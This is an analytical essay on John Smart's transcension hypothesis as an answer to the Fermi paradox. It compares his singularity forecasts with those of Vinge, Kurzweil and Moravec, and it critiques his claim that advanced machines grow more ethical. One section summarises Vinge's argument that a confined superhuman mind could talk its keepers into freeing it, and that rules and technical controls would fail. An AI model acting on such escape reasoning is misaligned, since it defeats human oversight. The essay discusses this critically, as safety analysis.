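If technological life is common, it is strange that we see no sign of it elsewhere in the galaxy. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where everybody was. Smart (2011), in a draft of *The Transcension Hypothesis*, cites an estimate that Earth-like environments nearer the galactic centre are one to three billion years older than Earth. Ships or probes moving at a modest fraction of the speed of light could reach every part of the galaxy in a few million years.

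Smart argued in a 2002 article that we detect no alien signals because advanced civilizations have left ordinary space-time. Giulio Prisco (2002), in *Practical Cosmology*, summarised the article for a mailing list when it appeared. According to his summary, soon after a civilization can contact others or expand outwards, it also learns how to leave for a more attractive environment, and does so. Departure sounds like a preference in this summary. Smart's *The transcension hypothesis*, published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2012, describes it as a stage of development that civilizations "invariably" reach. Smart (2021) is more cautious in *The Goodness of the Universe*, saying only that advanced intelligence "may be" fated to go this way.

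The theory allows some expansion before civilizations depart. In the 2011 draft, Smart expects intelligent robots to colonise the solar system soon, but he argues that systems spread only into neighbouring regions, until they reach a limit or produce the next level of complexity. He argues that civilizations don't leave beacons or send out probes before departing because a one-way message would make its recipients develop more like the sender, which would reduce the variety of knowledge available when the civilizations finally merged. In his view, all advanced civilizations would discover this and keep quiet on ethical grounds. Smart expects a future theory of information to prove the point. Until then, his explanation depends on every advanced civilization accepting an argument that humans have so far ignored.

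Smart proposes several observational tests. Astronomers should find planets that leak weak radio signals for a while and then stop, which he calls "radio fossils". Later, the visible signs of living planets and their atmospheres should disappear in the same way. Since civilizations closer to the galactic centre had a head start, an inner ring of the galaxy should also have unusually few living planets.

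Astronomers would need luck to catch a civilization in its radio phase. Suppose a million civilizations arose in the Milky Way, spread evenly over ten billion years, and each leaked signals for 200 years. On average, only 0.02 of them would be leaking at any moment. Even if astronomers saw a planet go quiet, they would need to interpret it carefully, because its inhabitants might have died out or switched from powerful transmitters to cables. A lack of signals from the inner ring would be similarly ambiguous, since stars are more crowded there and supernovae more frequent, so life may be rarer for ordinary reasons. To test Smart's explanation, astronomers would have to find many planets with life and then show that the shortage was greater than radiation could explain.

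A single expanding civilization would be much easier to notice, and it would break the rule that all of them leave. Smart replies that such civilizations would be "developmental failures", which he says are very rare late in the life cycle of any developing organism. If N civilizations arise and each has an independent chance f of expanding, the probability that none does is (1 − f)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−Nf) when f is small. With a million civilizations, f must be no more than about one in 1.4 million to give at least even odds that none expands.

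Organisms are nowhere near that reliable. About one human baby in thirty has a significant birth defect. An expanding civilization would be more like a cancer than a malformed embryo that dies, because it would survive and multiply after escaping the normal constraints, and cancer is common late in life. Smart needs a constraint much stronger than any known in biology. A law of physics might supply one. He suggests a connection between gravity and computation that draws complex systems inwards, but he describes it as "yet-unclear".

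The absence of alien signals does not settle whether Smart is right, because many other theories also predict it. Civilizations may be extremely rare, or die young. Robin Hanson and three co-authors argue that expanding civilizations will eventually fill the available space, which would explain why humans appeared so early in the life of the universe. If so, they argue, quiet civilizations are rare too. Moore (2022), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, considers their paper a significant advance. Smart's hypothesis, by contrast, requires many quiet civilizations and no loud ones. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, suggests that highly advanced minds might never build a technological civilization. In that case, silence would not mean that anyone had left, and Smart's stage of machine intelligence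 would not be universal.

Transcension still has defenders, though not always in Smart's form. *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis*, a preprint of July 2026, treats the paradox as a question about what humans are competent to detect. It argues that advanced intelligences escape detection because they have undergone an "unconstrained transcension". Smart's transcension is constrained, since development leaves mature civilizations no other route. Without that constraint, the theory doesn't need a cosmic embryo, but it does need another explanation for why no civilization stayed behind. It also loses some of its tests, such as Smart's prediction of where living planets should be missing. A theory in which advanced civilizations are only undetectable would fit any failure to find them.

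### A development that can stall

In *The Meaning of Life in a Developing Universe* (2010), the evolutionary theorist John Stewart shares much of Smart's picture but doubts that progress is automatic. He sees a long trend towards cooperation on larger scales, from molecules to cells, animals and societies. Larger groups can outcompete smaller ones if they can restrain cheats, as governments do, so the trend needs no built-in purpose. Once a society covers its whole planet, however, it has no immediate competitors, and selection no longer drives it to advance. Its members could go on using artificial intelligence and other technology to satisfy "stone age" desires indefinitely. To progress further, they would have to choose to do so and change their own motives enough to carry it out.

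Stewart also expects civilizations to move in a different direction, because he thinks they would gain a great deal by linking up across space and sharing knowledge. He notes that Smart also sees an advantage in such exchanges, but expects them to happen in small regions such as black holes. Stewart says nobody can yet decide between these views. He adds that other theories, such as a large number of universes with random constants or a simulation run from outside, explain the fine-tuned constants equally well. He considers it "far too early" to treat developmental theories as more than possibilities.

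Stewart advises acting as if the universe were developing, because a civilization that waited for proof might miss its chance to take part. One can accept this advice without believing the outcome is likely. Stewart's stalled planets are a serious difficulty for Smart. If civilizations, unlike embryos, decide whether to keep growing, their future depends on values and politics, which Smart classes as evolution and considers unpredictable.

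## How Smart differs from Vinge, Kurzweil and Moravec on prediction, timing and safety

Smart, Vinge, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec all expect machines to overtake human intelligence by about 2060. They give different reasons, which affect how far each thinks people can foresee or control the result. Vinge made his case in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Kurzweil in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and Moravec in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999).

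| | What drives the change | Expected date | What becomes of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Better hardware, and competition to use it | 2005–2030 | Anything from extinction to becoming superhuman themselves |
| Kurzweil | A general law by which technology speeds up | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | They merge with their machines |
| Moravec | Computers that help to design better computers | Human-level robots around 2040 | Robots succeed them, as children succeed parents |
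| Smart | A developmental process shared by Earth-like planets | About 2060 | They increasingly merge with machines more ethical than themselves |

### A feedback loop or a life cycle

Moravec gave the most exact account of the cause. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he related the world's knowledge, W, to the speed of its computers, V. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, so that V = exp(W) in suitable units.

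If people do all the research at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1. Knowledge grows linearly, W = t, and speed grows exponentially, V = exp(t), which is ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V = exp(W). Rearranging gives exp(−W) dW = dt. If W = 0 at the start, integration gives 1 − exp(−W) = t, and therefore V = 1/(1 − t). Speed reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite at t = 1. On Moravec's page the infinity falls at t = 0, but the curve has the same shape.

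He thought it most realistic that people would keep working while computers gradually overtook them, which he modeled as dW/dt = 1 + V. This equation also goes to infinity, after a long period in which knowledge grows at an almost constant rate.

Moravec himself called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". A faster circuit and a better sorting method multiply each other's benefits, but much new knowledge only replaces old knowledge. He therefore tried weaker assumptions in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), where he considered a quantity x that feeds its own growth according to dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n). Starting from x = 1, it becomes infinite at t = n. This happens at t = 1 for an exponent of 2, t = 10 for 1.1, and t = 100 for 1.01. The curve is an ordinary exponential only when the exponent is exactly 1.

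No physical computer can be infinitely fast, so some limit must stop the real process earlier. The equations cannot be used to determine whether the exponent exceeds 1, which is the useful question. Hal Finney, who had posted similar equations on a mailing list, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. In a message quoted in *Re: Hans Moravec*, he predicted diminishing returns and losses from coordinating ever more computers and people. The reply to Finney added that such exercises were attempts to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth.

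Kurzweil is closer to Smart. According to Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*, Moravec extended the exponential curve of computing back to machines that preceded the integrated circuit, and Kurzweil generalised accelerating change to all evolutionary processes. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that the rate of exponential growth was itself rising. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. Such growth can be faster than Moore's law without becoming infinite. One of Moravec's examples, dx/dt = x(1 + log x), gives x = exp(exp(t) − 1), which soon becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean a "rupture in the fabric of human history", and his forecast doesn't depend on anything becoming infinite.

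Smart offers no comparable equation. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he conceded that "we still don't have a science of that acceleration". Moravec's loop would speed up research on any planet where the exponent exceeded 1, whether or not its universe descended from earlier ones. A developmental process could include the loop as a late stage, but the loop alone predicts only how fast research advances. Smart needs the developmental claim because he also predicts where the process leads and how the resulting minds will behave.

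### What could stop it

Vinge wrote in his essay that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. Vinge is sometimes described as the theorist of an accidental singularity, in contrast to Smart's inevitable one, but in his essay only the trigger is accidental. He thought it might surprise even the researchers involved, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

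Vinge's prediction was conditional, however. He took seriously the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against thinking machines. He also reported a minority view that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which could have left the computers of 1992 ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In his 2005 talk at Smart's conference, Vinge also suggested that the best possible software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of capability, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what programs could do.

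Vinge called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely non-catastrophic scenario, though he added that the singularity could itself be catastrophic. He said that people were their own worst enemies and were all trapped in one small place.

Smart agrees with Vinge that nobody can halt the process. In the comments below his 2021 essay, he compared it to "a train that we could not stop even if we wanted to". But Vinge attributes this to rivalry between people, which might be weaker under a world government or among a less competitive species, while Smart's explanation is meant to hold on every Earth-like planet. Smart also treats disasters very differently, as events that stimulate complex networks. He argued that Earth's mass extinctions destroyed most species but little of life's genetic diversity, and that new forms then appeared faster than before. This gives little assurance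 that any particular species, including ours, would survive a disaster.

### Dates and slow or fast transitions

Smart's date is the latest of the four. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept to his original window, which still has four years left. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have the necessary processing power and memory in the 2020s. He argued that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware.

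Kurzweil and Moravec based their predictions on trends in computing, while Smart based his on the lengths of historical ages. Forecasting from computing trends has worked better so far. In 2021 Smart still thought general AI was "many decades away", but by 2026 software agents already had roughly the limited autonomy he had predicted for the 2040s.

In his 2005 talk, Vinge also distinguished two speeds of transition. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Udell (2005), a fellow speaker, explains in *Accelerating Change 2005*, an account of the conference, that a soft takeoff gives humanity a chance to adjust. Vinge found reasons for hope in a soft takeoff and placed Kurzweil and Moravec in the soft-takeoff camp. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff,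 which might follow from an innocent experiment or the climax of an arms race.

Smart belongs to the soft camp. According to Chou's record of the 2003 talk, he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would sense an approaching "hurricane" of change by the mid-2040s, more than a decade before the singularity.

Moravec's curve for computer speed, V = 1/(1 − t), shows that a long warning does not guarantee slow change at the end. If one unit of time is 50 years, computers take 45 years to become ten times faster and another four and a half to become a hundred times faster than at the start. The next tenfold gain takes about five months, and the one after that about 16 days. A society on this curve would have decades to notice what was happening but only weeks to respond at the end, unless some limit slowed the process first.

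Vinge thought that banning research was futile, and hoped that intelligence amplification would let researchers keep up with events. He wanted this work to be public and its benefits widely shared, because humanity as a whole was already a greater source of wisdom than any individual. But he did not claim that amplified people would be safe. His friend Mike Gannis pointed out that human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage", while a machine designed from nothing might be much less destructive. Vinge called this a valid objection, which is the closest he comes to Smart's confidence in machines.

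### Predicting what one cannot understand

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would largely end useful forecasting. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he called later events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". He didn't always keep to this limit, though. In 1993 he had proposed that superhuman minds would communicate at very high bandwidth and might copy, merge and divide parts of themselves.

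Kurzweil thought the limit on prediction was less strict. He compared the singularity to the horizon of a black hole, and pointed out that physicists can reason about a black hole's interior without having been there. Moravec went further and described a future economy in some detail. In *Robot*, people live in comfortable retirement on taxes paid by automated companies, while machines free of human control spread into space.

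In a 2001 essay, Smart mentioned Vinge's view that events after the singularity must be incomprehensible to existing humanity, "though we disagree". That is hard to reconcile with his statement later in the essay that, without some transition to "transhumanity", people would soon be unable to make real sense of a world run by computers. *What is the "Technological Singularity"?* (2004), from his own conference, Accelerating Change, similarly describes a singularity as a change governed by new laws that people cannot fully understand beforehand.

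Distinguishing broad stages from details removes most of the contradiction. Children can know that they will grow up, earn a living and perhaps become parents without understanding what adult life is like. Similarly, people might foresee that machine intelligence will arrive and become more compact without understanding what it thinks about. In his 2021 comments, Smart estimates as a rule of thumb that about 95 percent of change in complex living systems is unpredictable and 5 percent predictable, but that the 5 percent matters just as much in the long run. For example, he says that individual crimes in a city are hard to foresee, but police can forecast the number of crimes block by block.

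Smart places ethics in the predictable 5 percent, at least in outline, even though nobody has records of earlier machine civilizations to work from, as police have records of earlier crimes. But a superhuman mind's motives matter more for safety than whether it is compact, and they seem to be the very thing an unmodified person would struggle to understand.

### Why Smart expects ethical machines

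In the 2003 talk, Smart expected technological safety and oversight to be "one of our central concerns and enterprises" around 2050. He also expected machines by then to regulate and repair themselves, correct their mistakes quickly and become increasingly hard for humans to understand. Oversight would therefore be most difficult when it was most important, and much would depend on the machines' ability to correct themselves.

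Vinge had already argued that the two usual methods of control, confinement and rules, would fail. A confined mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers could eventually give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favor more dangerous designs. Smart expects an even greater difference in speed, with machines learning at least seven million times faster than people. At that rate, a machine would learn as much during an eight-hour shift of human supervision as a person would in about 6,400 years.

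Kurzweil shared Vinge's doubt about technical controls, because he thought a greater intelligence could always get around a lesser one's measures. He hoped that machines built into human bodies and brains would reflect human values. Smart also expects people to merge with machines, but he thinks the machines will be good because well-built networks in general survive and advance through cooperation, and grow more ethical and empathic as they become more complex. He points to histories by Norbert Elias, Steven Pinker and Rutger Bregman, which describe growing restraint or a human tendency towards cooperation. He concludes that postbiological life will be "more ethical, empathic, and more self-constrained than biological life could ever be", but admits that "There is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs."

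Smart argued in the essay that development becomes more reliable with age, since adults suffer fewer developmental failures than embryos. A commenter named Alex raised several objections on Centauri Dreams, which published the essay, and called this argument survivorship bias because embryos with serious defects die early, so the adults who remain look stable. Smart replied that he meant a survival curve, in which the odds of continuing to live actually improve until maturity. He thought the main cause was that an organism's regulatory systems grow stronger.

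Surviving civilizations might be peaceful on average because civilizations learn restraint as they mature, or because the violent ones destroy themselves. Both processes occur in organisms, but only the first would help an existing civilization, because a young one could expect to improve. The second would leave peaceful survivors without making any civilization safer. Smart says networks grow better "the longer we survive", which is compatible with either explanation and assumes that we survive.

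Alex also asked what Smart meant by a network and why it should keep improving. Alex pointed out that brains lose connections as they mature, and that well-connected systems can fail in cascades, as supply chains had recently shown. Smart answered that he meant the stability of a system's regulation, which rises as the brain prunes its connections. This describes brains reasonably well, but it weakens his essay's claim that goodness depends on complexity. If stability can rise while complexity falls, he needs to say which of them makes a machine ethical.

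Smart also answered that networks outlast their parts. When Rome fell, he noted, knowledge and technology continued to advance elsewhere. Even if he is right, a given part may not survive, and people worried about AI mostly worry about one part, humanity. Alex also suggested that robots might simply continue the single-minded pursuit of a goal that he saw in corporations. He called them "paperclip maximizers", after a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Smart replied that postbiological life was coming, which Alex had already accepted, and did not address what goals such machines would pursue.

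Smart has since remained optimistic and looked to biology for support. In *Danko Nikolic and John Smart on AI, Practopoiesis, and Autopoiesis*, Danaylov (2022) interviewed him about imitating living systems and how this might relate to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Elon University's *Posts Tagged John M. Smart* lists a May 2025 essay whose title forecasts that, beyond 2035, truly self-improving AI will be a new form of life that "Ethically Aligns With Humans' Sentience". A March 2026 essay calls the transition "not a cage" but "a chrysalis", an image less comforting than he seems to intend, since much of a caterpillar's body breaks down inside a chrysalis.

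In January 2026 Smart discussed the same transition on Daniel Faggella's podcast *The Trajectory*, in a series on which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. According to Faggella's summary, Smart presented artificial general intelligence as another "meta-system transition", comparable to the appearance of cells or brains, with huge gains in speed, agency and the ability to model the world. Those earlier transitions are evidence that a new level of organisation can be more capable than the old one, but weaker evidence that it treats the old one well, since the cells in an animal's body cooperate but the body also discards them by the billion.

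### A good average and a bad machine

Smart expects ethics to grow with complexity, but a more complex machine could recognize the ethical answer and still not act on it, as people sometimes do. Better behavior in newer AI models would not confirm his view, because developers also train models to behave well. A fair test would compare models that differ in capability but have the same safety training, and it would need agreed measures of complexity and ethics.

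Even then, one model would be weak evidence for or against Smart's claim, which is about networks "on average" and over long periods. He can treat a dangerous system as an exception and a well-behaved one as part of the trend. He distinguishes universal convergences, which appear in every system at a given level of development, from majority convergences, which appear in most. He says human ethics includes both, and that a good majority can police its criminals. Such policing works among people because no criminal is vastly more capable than everyone else, but a superhuman machine might be, especially after a hard takeoff.

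A favorable trend could also begin too late. Suppose the first generation of superhuman machines has a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and each later generation has half the risk of the one before. Although the risk eventually falls almost to zero, the total chance of catastrophe is still about 19 percent, and more than half of it comes from the first generation.
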